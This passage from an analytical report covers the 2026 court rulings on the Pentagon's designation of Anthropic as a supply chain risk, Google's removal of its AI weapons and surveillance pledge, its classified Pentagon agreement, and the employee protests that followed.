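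Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer had filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case. The concern is reasonable and would justify choosing another supplier, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic was likely to sabotage anything, since the company had stated its limits openly and offered to help with its own replacement.

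The D.C. Circuit disagreed, upholding the designation before it by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause important operations to fail. Anthropic has no off switch, so the more plausible danger is that a model refuses a task because of its training. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

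| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Year of law | 2010 | 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Designation struck down, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld, 25 September 2026 |
| Other measures | Government-wide ban and ban on contractors' unrelated business blocked | Not part of the case |

Both rulings can stand because they concern different designations, and neither court supervises the other. Appeals from Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit. The surviving designation is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, but other agencies can still use it. In April, after the courts' preliminary decisions, MeriTalk described the same division for defense contractors, who could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere.

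The courts' reasoning is much harder to reconcile. Lin and the D.C. Circuit reviewed decisions that the same officials made in the same week, but Lin found that the government acted to punish speech and the D.C. Circuit found that it did not. A higher court may have to resolve the disagreement.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. If a supplier's refusal to permit certain uses can itself count as a security risk, any lab that puts a limit in a Pentagon contract has to consider what the Pentagon might do if it later wants the limit removed.

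In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are too few to support a confident forecast. Anthropic's case was still open in mid-November.

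### The Pentagon's other suppliers

On 10 September, two weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. All the Maven and other Palantir work had moved months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reports his claim that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster. Michael was defending his own decision, and he offered no test results.

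One official at the same conference told Vincent that they paid for Claude themselves and did in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil could not build agents or work inside an email inbox, and the official blamed these missing features more than the platform's models.

The government never broke with Anthropic completely. In April the company was briefing agencies on Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. News reports cited by Lin said even the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

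## Google drops its pledge on weapons and surveillance

Radha Plumb gave TechCrunch the interview about AI and the kill chain in January 2025, a few weeks before Google changed its AI principles. Using military planning as her example, she said the Pentagon was speeding up the kill chain "so that our commanders can respond in the right time to protect our forces". She also said the Pentagon did not buy or operate fully autonomous weapons. The quotations here come from Futurism, and the TechCrunch article itself was not read.

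The labs had been much vaguer about where their products fitted into an attack. Anthropic and Palantir wrote about finding patterns and reviewing documents, and OpenAI and Anduril wrote about reducing operators' workload. Plumb, speaking for the customer, explicitly connected the planning tools to the kill chain. Her scenarios involved threats that "need to be prosecuted", which is military language for attacking them.

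Futurism called the interview a "mask-off moment". But the quotations include no figures, and a commander who has compared several responses may choose one that kills nobody. Futurism also doubted that human oversight would last under Trump. That concern is now better supported, since Trump ordered a revision of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive in June 2026.

The claim about speed now has stronger evidence. Task & Purpose, a military news site, confirmed that a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, who now holds Plumb's old job, is authentic. According to Stanley, the military used AI in Iran to "deploy over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". Former commanders told the site that this was less about AI in the kill chain than about faster analysis of when and where to strike, though the usual six-step definition of the kill chain includes that analysis.

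### What the 2018 pledge covered

Sundar Pichai announced Google's principles on the Google blog in June 2018, after the staff protest over Project Maven. The post listed four items under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue". Google deleted that section on 4 February 2025, although parts of two items have close equivalents in Google's current *AI Principles*.

| What Google would not pursue (2018) | Closest wording since February 2025 |
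|---|---|
| Technology likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk, the benefits had to substantially outweigh it | Google develops AI where likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |
| Weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help someone injure them | None |
| Technology that gathers or uses information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | None |
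| Technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights | Human oversight, due diligence and feedback to align AI with those same principles |

Headlines tended to shorten the pledge to "no weapons or surveillance", which overstates it. Kelleher (2018) noticed the problem in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, on the day Pichai published the pledge.

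The weapons item in the pledge depended on a technology's principal purpose. Software built to pick bombing targets would clearly have violated it. A general-purpose model that summarizes sixty drone reports for a targeting officer probably would not have, because its principal purpose is to process text. Google's critics could have replied that setting up the model for a targeting team was an "implementation" that directly facilitated injury, and the pledge didn't settle which reading was correct.

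The surveillance item was looser still. It allowed any surveillance that respected international norms, and governments disagree about what those norms are.

Pichai's post also said more broadly that Google was "not developing AI for use in weapons". The 2024 text of Google's *AI Principles* repeated the four items but not that statement, and said that "this list may evolve".

Google took on a good deal of government and military business while the pledge was in force. In 2021, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. The Next Web noted that the Pentagon also chose Google, in December 2022, as one of the suppliers for a $9 billion cloud program called the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability.

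Nimbus also shows how a contract can limit a company's ability to enforce its principles. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that the companies could not shut down their services in Israel or deny them to particular government bodies. Google said the work was not aimed at sensitive or classified military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence. But training materials leaked in 2022 indicated that Israel's defense ministry could use Google's tools for face detection and object tracking. If the ministry had used those tools in a way that broke the pledge, Google would have had trouble cutting it off.

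### The removal

Google announced the new principles partway through a blog post about its annual report on responsible AI. Demis Hassabis, head of its AI lab Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote in Google's *Responsible AI* that they were updating the principles to focus on "bold innovation", responsible development and collaboration. They did not mention removing the promises on weapons and surveillance.

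Bloomberg broke the story, according to Wilkins in *Google Quietly Walks Back Promise Not To Use AI for Weapons*. When AFP asked about the change, a Google spokesperson pointed to the same blog post, according to AFP's report in Fortune, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). TechCrunch published its own article on 4 February. This account was written without reading it, so it does not cover how TechCrunch explained the change or discussed the ethics.

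Hassabis and Manyika gave two main reasons. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies that share democratic values should work with governments to build AI that "supports national security".

The first reason has some merit. A test based on a technology's principal purpose works for a missile guidance system but works badly for a model that can write both school essays and military plans. However, Google could have rewritten the test to cover particular uses, and chose to delete it instead.

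The argument about competition is weaker. The old principles did not keep Google out of national security, since they let it work with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. It is also hard to see why a democracy would need a supplier willing to build surveillance systems that violate international norms.

Margaret Mitchell, who used to lead Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg the removal of the pledge was "erasing the work" of many people in AI ethics and activism at the company. She also predicted that Google "will probably now work on deploying technology directly that can kill people". Her first point is right, because the pledge was the main concession the Maven protesters had won on future work. Her prediction has only partly come true. There is no public evidence that Google has built a weapon since then, but it has agreed to supply a general-purpose model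 that the Pentagon could use to plan attacks.

The Plumb interview, which came shortly before Google's change, shows that the Pentagon wanted generative AI for military planning, so a company that dropped a weapons pledge could expect requests for it. Her remarks are not evidence about Google's technology. In the passages Futurism quoted, she named no model from Google or any other company, and the fact that she had once worked at Google doesn't show what the Pentagon was buying.

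### Gemini on GenAI.mil

Google was one of the four labs that won Pentagon prototype contracts in July 2025. Under its contract, Google was to brief the Pentagon on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries" and lead seminars on "responsible AI" deployment, according to papers obtained by The Intercept.

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil with Gemini as the first model. Officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow soon. The dispute with Anthropic kept Claude off the platform, and the other two arrived only on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Gemini therefore had no competitor there for almost nine months. Google added AI agents in March 2026.

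The platform grew quickly, although the Pentagon's figures are hard to reconcile. About 80,000 people used it at launch, and more than 1.3 million had tried it by the start of May. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June Emil Michael put the number of daily users at 1.5 million. It seems unlikely that more people used it every day than had ever tried it six weeks earlier, so Michael may have meant total users.

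Much of this work is ordinary, such as staff using GenAI.mil for job descriptions and reports to Congress. The platform's IL5 accreditation covers only unclassified data. Google's 2018 pledge would have allowed nearly all of this work, although OpenAI's old ban on military use would have ruled it out.

### The drone contest Google left

Google did turn down some weapons-related work after it dropped the pledge. It entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, then told the government on 11 February 2026 that it would not continue. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but internal records seen by Bloomberg showed that the withdrawal followed an ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

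This is the best evidence that Google's internal checks still had some effect without the pledge. OpenAI, by contrast, had joined two teams competing for similar work. But outsiders could not have learned Google's limits from its official explanation, and its published principles would not stop it from entering a similar contest next year. In a report on responsible AI that same month, Google (2026) said the 2025 principles still guided its work.

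### The classified agreement

On 27 April 2026 Google amended its Pentagon contract to allow classified work. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) cites a spokesperson as saying the change included access to Google's models through an API, which lets a customer's own software call a model. The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose", Google's version of the all lawful purposes terms that Anthropic had refused.

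The agreement mentions the same two dangers Anthropic had raised. Under it, the Pentagon should not use Google's AI for mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control". According to legal experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), this wording imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. The word "appropriate" also weakens the limit on weapons, because the Pentagon's own directive already requires "appropriate" human judgment and still permits autonomous weapons.

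Two other terms matter more in practice. Google has no right to veto "lawful government operational decision-making", and it must help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks. If Gemini refuses a lawful request from the targeting officer to rank five compounds for attack, the Pentagon can ask for a change to the filter, and Google has agreed to help.

That is hard to reconcile with Google's principles, which commit it to "rigorous design, testing, monitoring, and safeguards" against harmful outcomes. A spokesman said Google remained committed to the principle that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026). Even if that commitment is sincere, Google may have given up its means of enforcing it.

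Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, judged Google's terms more permissive than OpenAI's. OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use its models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, while Google's did not. Bullock also found that the clauses OpenAI had published did not require it to adjust filters, but cautioned that the unpublished clauses might undermine its assurances. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

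A Google DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan anonymously was less worried about the immediate danger, at least from weapons, because models like Gemini are too big and slow to run inside a drone. The researcher feared the precedent, since a company that accepts these terms now will find it hard to tighten them when its models are more capable.

On 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements to deploy AI on its classified networks. The release, headed *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, covers Impact Level 6 and a further tier it calls Impact Level 7. It describes the permitted activity as "lawful operational use" and mentions no other limits.

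It is unclear how much the military has used Gemini for classified work. When Michael discussed the models on Palantir's Maven system in September, he praised ChatGPT and Grok. He mentioned Gemini only when asking what would have happened if the Pentagon had relied solely on "Gemini or some other model that hadn't kept up with the frontier", Vincent reported. Nothing public yet shows that the military has used Gemini to help choose a target, but this is weak evidence that it hasn't, since the network is classified.

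### Employee protest

More than 600 employees, including more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, signed a letter urging Pichai to reject the classified deal, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They delivered it on 27 April. Google signed the agreement at 4 p.m. that day, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. The letter eventually drew about a thousand signatures, compared with roughly 4,000 for the Maven petition in 2018. Management told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the military.

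A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that protest had become harder because layoffs had weakened the staff's bargaining position and because Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. The DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the deal because Google had never clearly told them.

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic probably mattered at least as much. In 2018 Google could let one contract lapse and expect to lose little more than the revenue from it. By April 2026 it had seen the government designate Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing similar terms. That gave Google's executives a serious business reason to sign and a convenient way to justify the decision to their staff.

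Some of the protesters quit. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called it "shameful" and later explained the decision to leave in a July essay, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director also resigned over the Pentagon contracts.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, had worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. When she returned from maternity leave in August 2025, she asked to discuss Project Nimbus at a team meeting, and a senior manager refused. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped work the day after Google's classified deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on 20 October 2026. She objected to more than the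 contract's wording, because she no longer believed Google's technology would do more good than harm.

Liguori spoke out despite a lifetime agreement not to disparage Google. In early November, Breese reported, an executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce that clause against former employees who criticize it. Much of what the public knows about the April agreement came from leaks and employees, so the concession could make future deals easier to scrutinize. But the announcement was to UK staff, and it is unclear whether a former employee in California could speak as freely.
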